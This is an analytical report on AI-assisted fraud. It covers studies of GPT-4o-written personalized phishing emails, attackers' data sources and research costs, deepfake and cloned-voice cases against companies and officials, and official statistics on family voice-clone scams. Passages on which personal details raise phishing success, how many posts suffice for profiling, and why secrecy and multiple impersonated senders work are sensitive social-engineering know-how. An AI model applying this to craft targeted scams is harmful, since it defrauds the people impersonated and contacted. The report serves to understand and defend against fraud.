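In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested which personal facts make fraudulent emails more effective. They asked 180 American workers for their name, workplace, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker, and a short description of a project the two shared. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote eight fraudulent emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of personal detail. The workers rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

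| Facts that GPT-4o received | Average convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Convincingness rose by an average of 2.4 points per level, and the odds of intending to click rose by 28%. The odds are the number of people who would click divided by the number who would not, so the percentage who would click rose by much less than 28 points. Only the fourth level produced clearly more intended clicks than the first. As in the Indiana experiment, the most helpful fact may have been the name of somebody the recipient knew. When the supposed sender mentioned the coworker, 47.3% would have opened the link, compared with 31.0% when the email came from a department. But all the emails that mentioned the coworker were at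 the fourth level, so the project may explain part of the difference.

The experiment measured intentions, not clicks. The workers knew the emails were fake, and they had supplied the facts themselves, so the facts were more reliable than an impostor's research would be.

Even so, workers found faults in some emails. When explaining why an email did or did not convince them, they made 329 comments about how well it fitted their job, and a third of these were negative. One worker was asked to fetch lesson plans but didn't use any, and another noticed a reference to a team that did not exist. Of 62 comments about the communication channel, 58 were negative, often because the worker would have expected a phone call or a Microsoft Teams message. In a thesis experiment, Maroni (2026) found that an email had to get the recipient's name right to stay credible.

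Each detail an impostor adds is therefore a risk. A vague story about an accident gives the porter's father little to check, but a story about his son crashing while driving to work fails if the father knows his son takes the bus.

Correct details may also make people less likely to report an email. Among the workers who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, and more would have deleted it instead. If employees behave this way in practice, a company's security team may hear less about the best-researched attacks.

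### How many posts it takes

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) measured how quickly a person's public posts stop providing new information. They collected up to 20 recent posts from each of 200 randomly chosen public Instagram profiles, 3,268 posts in all. They calculated the entropy of the captions and image descriptions, which measures how varied the content is on a scale from 0 to 1.

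The entropy rose steeply over the first three posts. After the fifth, each new post added less than 0.03, and by the tenth less than 0.01. The variety of information types, such as people, organizations and places, also leveled off between the eighth and twelfth posts. The researchers concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts.

That conclusion holds for an impostor who needs any plausible story, but less well for one who needs a particular fact. New names kept appearing at about 0.6 per post, with no sign of stopping. Ten posts may be enough to show that someone plays music and travels a lot, but their sister's name might not appear until the fortieth.

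Extra facts also add little if the email doesn't include them. The profiles contained eight or nine distinct names on average, but the AI-written emails used only one or two details about the person, and the model made up most of the rest. This may be another reason long profiles did not help in the German experiment.

Deleting old posts therefore protects people only if it removes the facts that an impostor needs. Hiding a list of relatives might do more, since an impostor can use the list to connect a person whose voice they can copy with someone who would recognize it.

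### Where the facts come from

People publish much of the information themselves. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) reports that accounts on Instagram, X and TikTok are public by default, while Facebook shows posts to friends unless the user changes the setting. Casoria and Romano built software that profiled 14 volunteers from their LinkedIn and Facebook pages. About 98% of the facts it extracted were correct. It also guessed things the volunteers had not stated, such as how much access they had at work, and they rated these guesses 4.7 out of 5 on average. The group was small, and people may readily agree with descriptions of themselves, but the result suggests that a profile can reveal more than its owner stated.

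Employers, universities and clubs also publish facts about people. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Profiling for Pennies* that these organizations put out newsletters and announcements to promote themselves and are reluctant to delete them. Czybik and colleagues found many of the addresses in their study in staff directories and on department websites. An impostor who wants to reach a company's accounts department may find a staff page with names and job titles more useful than anything a clerk there has posted.

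Data brokers collect information about people from many sources and sell it. Pipl, for example, combines people-search databases, public records and social media, according to Casoria and Romano. People who have never used social media may still appear in a broker's database, although some laws let people have their records deleted.

Data breaches expose things people never intended to publish, such as customer records that may link the porter's father to his phone number and address. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues describe breached data as more expensive and harder to obtain than public posts. An impostor looking for many victims may therefore start with the posts and turn to breached data only when a promising victim's phone number is missing.

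### What it costs to research one person

Several groups have measured how long the research takes by hand and what it costs with software. Their tasks differed, so the table shows only the rough size of the saving.

| Researchers | By hand | With AI | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | About 34 minutes | About 4 cents | Profile and email |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7 minutes | Under 3 cents | Profile and email |
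| Casoria and Romano | Not measured | 14–18 cents | Profile from two social networks |
| Chen and colleagues (*Profiling for Pennies*) | 18 minutes | Under $3 | Detailed profile |

Cheaper research can also be less accurate. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen and colleagues gave their software only the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. With GPT-4o, the software took about five minutes per person and found 70 facts on average, of which 92% were correct. Human experts found 15, all correct. The software's profiles therefore contained five or six errors each on average, and an impostor wouldn't know which facts were wrong. The scientists were also easier to research than most people because they had an unusually large public presence. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, their software profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

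### When targeting pays

For a long time, the work of researching each target protected most people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) explains that an attack requiring effort for each victim reaches far fewer people than an automated one, so the attacker has to pick victims with much more to lose than average. Because fewer than 2% of Americans had above-average wealth at the time, a targeted attacker did best to ignore nearly everyone. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* adds that criminals need a cheap way to find suitable victims in a large population.

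AI weakens this protection, because research no longer takes much human effort. Researching a person pays when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *g* > *c*

where *p*₀ is the chance of success without research, *p*₁ the chance with it, *g* the gain from a successful attack and *c* the cost of the research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful call to a family brings in $2,000, and that one call in 2,000 succeeds without research and one in 400 with it. Research then raises the expected gain per call from $1 to $5. If the impostor spends half an hour on the research and values that time at $20 an hour, it costs $10 and leaves the impostor $6 worse off per family. If software does the same work for 20 cents, the impostor is $3.80 better off.

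Researching a target is worthwhile if the possible gain is at least the cost of the research divided by the increase in the chance of success. In this example, the gain must be at least $5,000 for research by hand and $100 for research with software. The porter's father might lose $2,000, so researching him is worthwhile only with software.

The calculation leaves out the other costs of an attack, such as moving the money and the risk of arrest. If each call also takes ten minutes of the impostor's time, worth $3.33, a researched call still earns $1.47 on average, while an unresearched one loses $2.33.

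Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation for phishing emails, assuming that each victim loses $136. They had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used a rate of 2.35% from legitimate marketing. At American wages, a human expert would lose $31 for each hour of work, and a fully automated attacker would make $66. With their lowest rate, 0.6%, the automated attacker would also lose money. They assumed that the experts spent half an hour on every email, although in the experiment the experts had written one email for their whole group, so the advantage of automation may be smaller than they calculated.

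AI matters less for attacks on large companies, because criminals could already afford to research them. If a false invoice to the chief executive's company would bring in $200,000, the same increase of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of success is worth $400, which pays for 20 hours of research by hand at the impostor's rate of $20 an hour.

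## What data did impostors use against companies and officials?

Impostors who attacked companies and governments between 2024 and 2026 mostly copied people whose voices and faces anybody could find online, so a shortage of recordings seldom limited them. Their success depended more on whether their story fitted the recipient's work and whether the recipient checked it with someone the impostors didn't control.

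Six cases have enough public detail to compare. Police said where the recordings came from only in the Arup case. For the other five, the table lists material that the impostors could have found but may not have used.

| Person copied | Data available | Evidence of AI | Channel | Loss and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief and other staff of Arup, 2024 | Video and audio on YouTube | Statements by police and the company | Message, then video meeting | About US$26 million; the employee checked only after paying |
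| Chief executive of Ferrari, 2024 | Public appearances; name and profile for a WhatsApp account | Unnamed insiders | WhatsApp and phone | None; the caller failed a personal question |
| Italy's defense minister, 2025 | Speeches and interviews; a kidnapping story close to the news | The minister, prosecutors and people who took the calls | Phone | Almost €1 million; one target paid, and prosecutors froze the money |
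| US officials, including Marco Rubio, 2023–2025 | Speeches and interviews; officials' contacts | FBI notices and a State Department cable | Texts, voicemails and Signal | No known success in the Rubio case |
| Lawyer known to the chairman of Fideuram, 2026 | Probably talks or company videos; names and roles of bank staff | Press reconstruction and unnamed sources | WhatsApp, phone and email | €95 million sent; €36–39.5 million still missing |
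| Officer in Osceola County, Florida, 2026 | A photograph; source of the voice unknown | A police statement | Voicemail | No reported loss |

### A secret deal at Arup and at Ferrari

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a "confidential transaction", seemingly from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then brought him into a video meeting. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*, he dropped his doubts because the people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized. Dezeen reports that the supposed finance chief asked him to make 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million, to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

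Baron Chan, a senior officer in the Hong Kong police, told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the employee was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the people they impersonated on YouTube. They made the fake footage in advance, and the employee did not converse with the fake participants, so the fraudsters did not have to fake a live conversation.

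The fraudsters did need to know who in Hong Kong could release such large sums, and whose instructions that person would follow. How they found out is not public. Arup told Fortune (2024) that "fake voices and images were used" and that its internal systems had not been compromised. This suggests they used ordinary sources such as staff pages and professional profiles, or perhaps an earlier phone call in which someone told them.

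The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with the head office in the UK. He had been suspicious at the start, but the fraudsters supplied the evidence that reassured him.

About six months later, an impostor tried a similar story on the carmaker Ferrari. According to Harrison Dupré's *Ferrari Exec Suspects Call From CEO Is Deepfaked*, an account with the name and profile of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but not his usual number, contacted an executive on WhatsApp. ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* reports that in the call that followed, the impostor said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential, and described a deal that might run into trouble over China and needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates.

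MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* notes that the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent. Accents are hard to clone, so if this was a clone, the impostor probably had a good model or a good recording. Recordings of Vigna are easy to find because he regularly speaks to investors and journalists.

The executive nevertheless noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, Fortune (2024) reported. An impostor with every public recording of Vigna would also have failed, because the answer came from a private conversation. But the check depended on the executive asking the question, and a busier or more deferential colleague might have ignored the unfamiliar number and odd intonation that gave him reason for doubt.

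### A chairman who knew the lawyer's voice

In February 2026, Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million to fraudsters. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) follows the reconstruction in a Milan court's seizure decree, which shows how many people the fraudsters impersonated.

On February 23, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. Molesini didn't recognize the number as Messina's, but the message's familiar tone and references convinced him. The impostor wanted help with the urgent and secret purchase of a foreign bank. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), he said technical problems prevented Intesa from making the payments itself. A total near €100 million was normal for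 such a deal, and Fideuram manages about €450 billion.

Then a man phoned, claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. Molesini knew the real Nastasi personally, and the voice sounded like his. The caller sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

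The fraudsters also prepared Dario Tramarin, the head of finance and treasury, who would carry out the payments. Someone posing as the company's chief executive sent him a WhatsApp message telling him to expect an urgent and confidential request from Molesini. Molesini's request then seemed to confirm the message, and each man gave the other a reason to believe the story.

Fideuram made the first transfer, of €4.98 million, the same day. It made six more on February 24 and four on February 25, all four to one company's account in Hong Kong. By then Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, had warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram recovered the €42.6 million sent to Hong Kong, and the authorities blocked another €13.1 million in Portugal. By Williams's figures, about €39.5 million is still missing. Reuters, in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's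 top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), puts the amount at €36 million and reports that prosecutors are not investigating Molesini.

The fraudsters copied the lawyer's voice, but in all these accounts the supposed Messina only sent text. Messina has given far more interviews and speeches than Nastasi, so a lack of audio can't explain that choice. The fraudsters may have expected a chairman to notice mistakes in a conversation with the head of his own group, or to ask questions they couldn't answer, whereas a lawyer confirming the details of a deal has less to say.

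Much of the context data was public, including the bank's ownership and its managers' names and roles. The source of the private data is harder to trace. The fraudsters knew, or guessed correctly, that Molesini would recognize Nastasi, and they had phone numbers for both Molesini and Tramarin. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) stresses that they did not have to break into any computer system. The private data could still have come from insiders, earlier data breaches or stolen messages.

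### Ransom money for a minister

In early February 2025, callers using the name of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, asked some of the country's richest people for money to free journalists supposedly held hostage in the Middle East. The story fit recent news, because Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only weeks earlier (Gulf News, *Suspects identified in Italy minister fake voice scam*).

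Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million in two payments. The calls appeared to come from government offices, and Moratti believed that the Bank of Italy would repay him, according to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*. "It all seemed real. They were good," he told *La Repubblica*. The callers allegedly asked him for another million, ANSA (2025) reported. Prosecutors traced the money to a Dutch bank account and froze it within days.

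Moratti was the only target who paid. The others included Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, Diego Della Valle of Tod's, and the families behind the drug company Menarini and the gunmaker Beretta. The impostors had the same recordings of Crosetto and much the same story for every target, so a difference in likeness data can't explain why only one paid. However, some targets may never have heard the cloned voice. Espansione TV (2025) reports that prosecutors took statements from people who had spoken to the false minister, to a false general or to others posing as his staff.

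The impostors needed to know only a target's phone number, that the target was wealthy enough to pay, and that a call from a minister would seem plausible. This made the attempt easy to repeat, and at least six approaches produced one payment of nearly a million euros. The impostors would have kept it if Moratti had complained later or the money had already left the Dutch account.

### Messages from US officials

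The impostors in these Italian cases wanted money, while those who posed as senior US officials often wanted access to accounts. In a notice of May 15, 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the recipients were current or former officials, or people those officials knew. After friendly conversation, the sender might suggest moving to another messaging platform and provide a link that gave the impostors access to the recipient's account.

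Taking over an account in this way gives impostors context data for their next attempt. The FBI noted that they could use the contact details in it to reach the victim's colleagues and acquaintances, or to pose as one of them. Unlike a YouTube interview, a private contact list also shows whom an official talks to. The first message can therefore be fairly crude, as long as some recipients respond.

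In mid-June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, leaving voicemails for two of them and texting another an invitation to talk on the app. The likely aim was to gain "access to information or accounts", according to a State Department cable described in Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025).

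Rubio has given speeches and interviews for decades, so recordings of his voice were easy to find. The impostor also needed working contact details for five senior politicians, which are much harder to find. The disguise was weak, since the Signal account's display name was an email address that didn't work, according to ASIS International. The headline of Geo News' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025) implies that the impostor succeeded, but Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone. Recipients may have kept silent for diplomatic reasons, so the outcome is uncertain.

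The FBI widened its warning in December. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) reports that the agency had evidence of such impersonations going back to 2023, some of them aimed at officials' relatives and acquaintances. Impostors proposed meetings with high-ranking people, asked for copies of personal documents, or requested a wire transfer. Some of the relatives and acquaintances must have known the official's voice well, but the FBI's warnings don't include success rates, so it is unclear from them whether that familiarity protected anyone.

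### How solid is the evidence of AI?

The evidence of AI use is strongest for Arup. The police and the company both said that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, and it would be very hard to stage a meeting full of recognizable colleagues without software. The evidence in the Rubio case is a government cable to embassies and consulates. The State Department had the messages to examine but has not published an analysis of them.

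The other cases depend more on what people thought they heard. In the Crosetto case, ANSA first reported that the callers had "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice, and prosecutors relied partly on statements from people who had taken the calls. Those people could say that the voice resembled the minister's, but not whether software produced it. Müller and Choong found that listeners also often mistake genuine speech for fake, so a witness's memory of a mechanical tone is weak evidence too. That applies to the Ferrari executive, whose story reached the press through unnamed people while the company declined to comment.

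In the Fideuram case, the claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice comes from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* and from two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. The lawyer himself, Nastasi, had nothing to do with the call. A skilled mimic on a bad line could conceivably have fooled someone who expected to hear him. People who have lost a great deal of money also have some reason to prefer the explanation that the technology would have fooled anyone.

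Fraudsters used the story of a secret deal before voice cloning was widely available. Williams recalls a US case, which ended in 2018 with a 43-month sentence, in which a ring posing as company executives took more than a million dollars by persuading employees to send money for confidential takeovers. il Giornale lists earlier frauds against large Italian companies, including €5.5 million from the betting company Sisal and €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and describes the cloned voice at Fideuram as a step up from them. The Fideuram transfers were more than five times the Maire Tecnimont loss. But Fideuram was a bank with money ready to send, and the fraudsters had also prepared several false identities, so nobody can say how much of the difference the voice made.

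Two further investigations in Milan may provide better evidence if investigators recover recordings of the calls, which they could test instead of relying on memory. According to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), a manager at another bank authorized about €24 million in payments in May 2026 after a similar deception, and a smaller institution lost about €2 million. Both allegedly involved cloned voices, and prosecutors have so far found no link between the three cases.

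### Why some attempts worked

The impostors at Arup, Ferrari and Fideuram all presented the payment as secret. Secrecy explains an unfamiliar phone number and gives the recipient a reason not to ask a colleague. It works best when the supposed sender has power over the recipient, because an employee who checks then appears to distrust the boss. A minister has no such power over a fashion designer, which might be one reason most of the people contacted by the Crosetto impostors kept their money. But reporters have not explained why each of them refused.

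The victims had evidence that seemed to confirm the fraudsters' story, but all of it came, directly or indirectly, from the fraudsters. The Arup employee doubted the first message, then joined a meeting that seemed to settle the matter. Molesini had a lawyer's call and documents to support what he had read on WhatsApp, and Tramarin had a message that matched the chairman's request. Impersonating several people made the story more convincing than a better imitation of one person would have, because a recipient who hears the same thing from two sources tends to assume that they are independent.

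The Ferrari executive also questioned the impostor on a call the impostor had started, but he asked for something that only the real Vigna was likely to know. At Fideuram, Banco BPI was the first outside party reported to have raised the alarm. It had no reason to defer to the supposed Messina and judged the payments by how they looked. Its warning came after most of the transfers had gone out, but early enough to help save more than half of the money.

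An impostor with better context data can also pass a weak check. If the Ferrari impostor had stolen Vigna's messages, he might have known the title of the book. The story of a confidential deal required much less research, since almost any large company could be negotiating an acquisition. In these cases, general knowledge of how companies work was enough to start a conversation, and impostors needed private knowledge only when somebody asked a question.

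### When recordings are less plentiful

Executives and ministers are useful to impersonate because they can order payments or grant access, and people in these positions also tend to appear on video. These cases therefore can't show what would have happened if recordings had been scarce. News coverage also biases the sample toward prominent people, because reporters are more likely to hear about the impersonation of a minister than of a department manager.

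A case from Florida fits the pattern less well. In October 2026, police there said that scammers had cloned the voice of Steve Moser, an officer in Osceola County, and left a resident a voicemail about a supposed arrest warrant. The scammers also used his picture. Moser's rank is unclear because Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, calls both him and Chris Blackmon sheriff, and the web address of the local report she cites refers to a captain. The police have not said where the scammers got samples of Moser's voice.

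A county officer probably has far fewer public recordings than Rubio or Vigna, but one television interview or video from a community event would have been enough, and his voicemail greeting might have been too. The resident may not have known how Moser sounded. If so, any confident voice would have worked on the call, and the clone would have mattered only if the resident searched for Moser online and compared the voices. A quick search would then have turned up a real name, face and voice, which it wouldn't for an invented officer. Cole reports similar warrant and jury-duty scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania for which local accounts don't explicitly mention cloning, so the scam evidently doesn't depend on it.

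Nastasi is the more worrying exception. He is the managing partner of a law firm's Italian office and not widely known, and Il Post could only suggest recordings that somebody might have used to copy his voice, such as interviews, conferences and company videos. If the reports of cloning are right, the copy still convinced Molesini, who knew him. The Fideuram case would then be evidence that knowing a voice doesn't reliably protect the listener, at least when a message from a trusted superior has already prepared him for the call. It is a single case, and Molesini was listening to a business acquaintance rather than his own child.

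## Are cloned voices being used against ordinary families?

Fraudsters probably clone private people's voices to defraud their relatives, but nobody has shown how often. In the best-known cases, the main evidence of cloning is that a parent or spouse recognized the voice. Complaints to the authorities suggest these frauds are a small part of reported fraud, although the figures don't show whether a voice was cloned or a human actor's.

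### A schoolgirl in Arizona

On January 20, 2023, Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, got a call from an unknown number and heard crying in a voice that seemed nearly identical to that of her 15-year-old daughter Brie, who was away. The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* reports that the caller demanded $1 million for Brie's return, but dates the call to April. DeStefano later described the call to a Senate subcommittee, and it became one of the standard examples of a voice-cloning scam.

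Brie had no public social media accounts, but she had given interviews about school and sports. One interview would have contained more than the few seconds of speech that a clone needs. The caller would still have had to find it and connect Brie with her mother's phone number. It is unclear whether the caller did this or only guessed that the woman who answered had a daughter.

Inside Edition's *Mom Who Thought Daughter Was Kidnapped in AI Scam Urges Congress* attributes to DeStefano herself the claim that AI copied the voice. Fox 10 Phoenix's *AI kidnapping scam targets Arizona mother* reports that she told senators a loved one's voice is "as unique as a fingerprint". Brie had not made the call, so cloning would be the obvious explanation if DeStefano had recognized the voice correctly. But a frightened mother may mistake a stranger's crying for her daughter's, so her certainty doesn't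 settle whether the voice was cloned.

### Five and a half hours in California

The case Arshad reports began in May 2026, when Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran from Martinez, California, answered a call from a local number. According to her account in Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), a man asked, "Who is this?" When she asked him the same thing, he said he was someone she needed to talk to. He then asked whether her daughter was prone to panic attacks. After that, she heard what sounded like her daughter Sarah, sobbing and apologizing.

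The man said a Mexican drug cartel had taken Sarah, who is 37. Del Mastro and her husband followed his orders for five and a half hours, and she wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she finally phoned Sarah, she learned her daughter had been at work as usual.

At the start of the call, the man seemed to know little about the family, since a caller who had researched them would not need to ask who had answered. The question about panic attacks might have come from private knowledge or been a guess that would fit many people. It also gave Del Mastro an explanation for the next sound she heard. "And she's having a panic attack," she told Fox News, describing the voice. Someone who expects to hear their daughter panicking will probably overlook much that sounds wrong.

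As the story spread, writers and officials became more certain that the callers had cloned Sarah's voice. *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026) described the cloning as suspected, and the police were still investigating. In July, the witness list for the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a hearing on fraud against older people, described Del Mastro as a "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". Retirement Living wrote after the hearing that scammers had "apparently" cloned the voice. By October, Arshad's headline stated the cloning as fact, although the police were still investigating. Neither Leib nor Arshad mentions a recording of the call, a forensic test or a particular clip of Sarah that the callers could have copied.

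### A husband who was not fooled

In September 2026, TechRadar's *It 100% sounded just like her* quoted a man's post on the social network X about a phone call he had received. The caller seemed to be his wife, and she said she had forgotten her wallet and needed the credit card to pay for gas. But his wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He noticed an odd cadence but wrote that he would otherwise have believed the caller.

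He kept the conversation going for a while and thought the replies came too fast for AI. He guessed that the caller was using a voice filter, software that converts a live speaker's voice into someone else's. A human impostor does the talking, so there is no delay while a machine generates an answer.

This husband was in a better position to judge than either mother, because he was not terrified and his wife was in the same house. But the evidence is a single post on X, in which he wrote that he wished he had recorded the call. If the voice was a clone, the caller had a sample of the wife's voice and knew her husband's number, but didn't know what car she drove. TechRadar's quotation doesn't explain where the sample might have come from.

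### Why it is hard to tell a clone from an actor

Few people record their phone calls, so investigators usually have to rely on the recipient's memory. A frightened parent's memory is weak evidence, because crying changes a voice and most parents of adults have not heard their children cry in years.

The cases that reach the news are also a biased sample, because people have a story to tell only if the voice convinced them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang plays the same recording of a sobbing woman to 10,000 people. If 3,000 of them have a daughter, and one in 100 of those parents is frightened enough to think they recognize her, 30 people will sincerely report hearing their daughter's voice, even though the gang didn't copy anyone's.

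Fraudsters used human actors to impersonate relatives on the phone before voice cloning became cheap, so a successful call is not evidence of a cloned voice. Better evidence would be a recording of the call, or cloning software and clips of the relative on a suspect's computer. A fake picture would be easier to examine than a voice because it stays on the recipient's phone. In December 2025, the FBI warned about criminals who used altered "proof-of-life" media in fake kidnappings.

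### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the roughly one million complaints made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. The label means only that the reported information mentions AI, so it includes people who merely suspected AI and leaves out people who heard a clone without realizing it. The label is also new, and the FBI's three-year comparison for older victims has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so the data can't yet show a trend.

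Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. The FBI classes "distress" scams, in which callers use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, as confidence fraud. It says victims claimed losses of just over $5 million to these scams. That is about 0.6% of the total, or some 930 losses the size of Del Mastro's.

The FBI doesn't publish the number of distress complaints. Confidence and romance scams together produced 626 complaints that mentioned AI. Fake kidnappings might appear under extortion, which had 1,764, since each complaint gets only one crime type. Even if all 2,390 were about cloned relatives, they would be about one in 420 complaints to IC3. Most are probably about something else, such as online romances or threats to publish sexual images. But the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints,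 so the rest could include some family cases.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes its larger database in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). It received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, including more than a million about impostors, who took $3.5 billion. The database includes reports passed on by IC3, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some victims twice. In June 2026, the FTC (2026) reported that nearly $1 billion of the impostor losses went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. The release does not break down the remaining $1.6 billion or so, and it gives no figure for fake relatives or for AI. According to Quartz (2026), about four in five people who reported an impostor lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700.

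*Top Scams of 2025* (2026) reports complaints made to Fraud.org, a service run by the National Consumers League, a US advocacy group. Impostors posing as family or friends made up 1.62% of complaints, with a median loss of $434. The category fell by about 1% from 2024, while phishing rose by 86%. These figures include all such impostors, whether or not they used AI.

| Source | What it counts | Figure for 2025 | How it records AI |
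|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints that mention AI | 22,364; $893 million lost | From what people reported |
| FBI | Losses to "distress" scams | Just over $5 million | FBI describes the scam as using cloned voices; victims claimed the losses |
| FTC | Reports of impostors of all kinds | Over 1 million; $3.5 billion lost | No AI figure published with these totals |
| *Top Scams of 2025* | Complaints about fake family or friends | 1.62% of complaints | No separate AI category |

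All of these figures leave out most victims. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that data limitations prevent the agencies from calculating the total number of scam complaints.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Saleem (2026), in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*, reports that Chinese authorities have warned of fraudsters who clone the voices of friends and relatives from five seconds of audio. The largest loss Saleem mentions is 4.3 million yuan, about $635,000. The warning shows official concern, but Saleem doesn't give the number of cases or explain how anyone established that the voices were cloned.

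### Where the larger numbers come from

Much larger figures for AI fraud are easy to mistake for measurements of voice cloning. AARP, an organization for older Americans, describes the FBI's $893 million as losses tied to AI-related scams, "including voice cloning for 'family in distress' calls". This is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that such calls account for much of the money.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes a report in which the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans lost $6.3 billion to AI fraud in 2025. The group estimated total losses to online crime that year at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI. Multiplying the FBI's AI figure by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the group appears to have assumed that victims of AI fraud report it about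 as often as other victims do, and the estimate contains no new evidence about AI. According to the summary, AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI gives the AI label only to complaints that it also counts under another type of crime, so the $148.2 billion total should already include that amount.

The multiplier is uncertain. Ben Winters, director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, put the true cost of online scams at between 7 and 25 times the reported losses in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026). At that range, the $5 million in reported losses to distress scams would become $35–125 million, still far below the reported losses to AI-related investment fraud.

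A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who never complained. Arshad cites one by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025. About 12% of the scams reported in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. If that share applied to all 15 million, 1.8 million adults would have lost money to a scam involving AI, about 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI.

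Underreporting can explain much of that gap, but the survey also depends on what people believe happened to them. Arshad notes that the 12% may be too low because victims don't always realize that a scammer used AI. It could also be too high, since listeners often mistake genuine speech for fake. The figure covers AI of every kind, including fake advertisements and chatbot-written messages, so it doesn't measure the share of people who lost money to a cloned voice.

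Another popular claim is that three seconds of audio produce a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. Arshad traces it to tests by McAfee, which sells security software and so benefits when people worry about scams. The tests measured the quality of clones, not how many families have received one. Like other similarity scores, the 85% figure also means little unless we know which program calculated it.

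### How often it happens, and to whom

Judging by the FBI's figures, at most a few thousand Americans a year report a cloned relative to the bureau, and probably far fewer. The number who receive such calls could be many times larger, because most fraud victims don't complain and people who hang up have even less reason to. None of the figures supports the claim that cloned voices have made family fraud much more common. If they had, complaints to Fraud.org about fake relatives would probably have risen in 2025, when cloning was already cheap and good. Fraudsters may have replaced some human impersonators with clones without making more calls, or most may not bother with cloning.

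Cloning a relative's voice requires a scammer to research each family, whereas a caller who uses the same sobbing voice for everyone needs only a list of phone numbers. Even if this research is easy, it is worthwhile only if the clone makes a frightened parent noticeably more likely to send money, and no experiment has measured whether it does.

It is also unknown whether fraudsters target families less when their members have little audio online. The FBI and Gallup classify victims by age, but the victim is the person who answers the phone, not the person whose voice the caller imitates. Gallup's finding that people of all ages were about equally likely to be scammed therefore doesn't show whether relatives of frequent posters get more of these calls. To find out, researchers would have to ask families who received the calls, and similar families who didn't, how many recordings of the relative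 were public.

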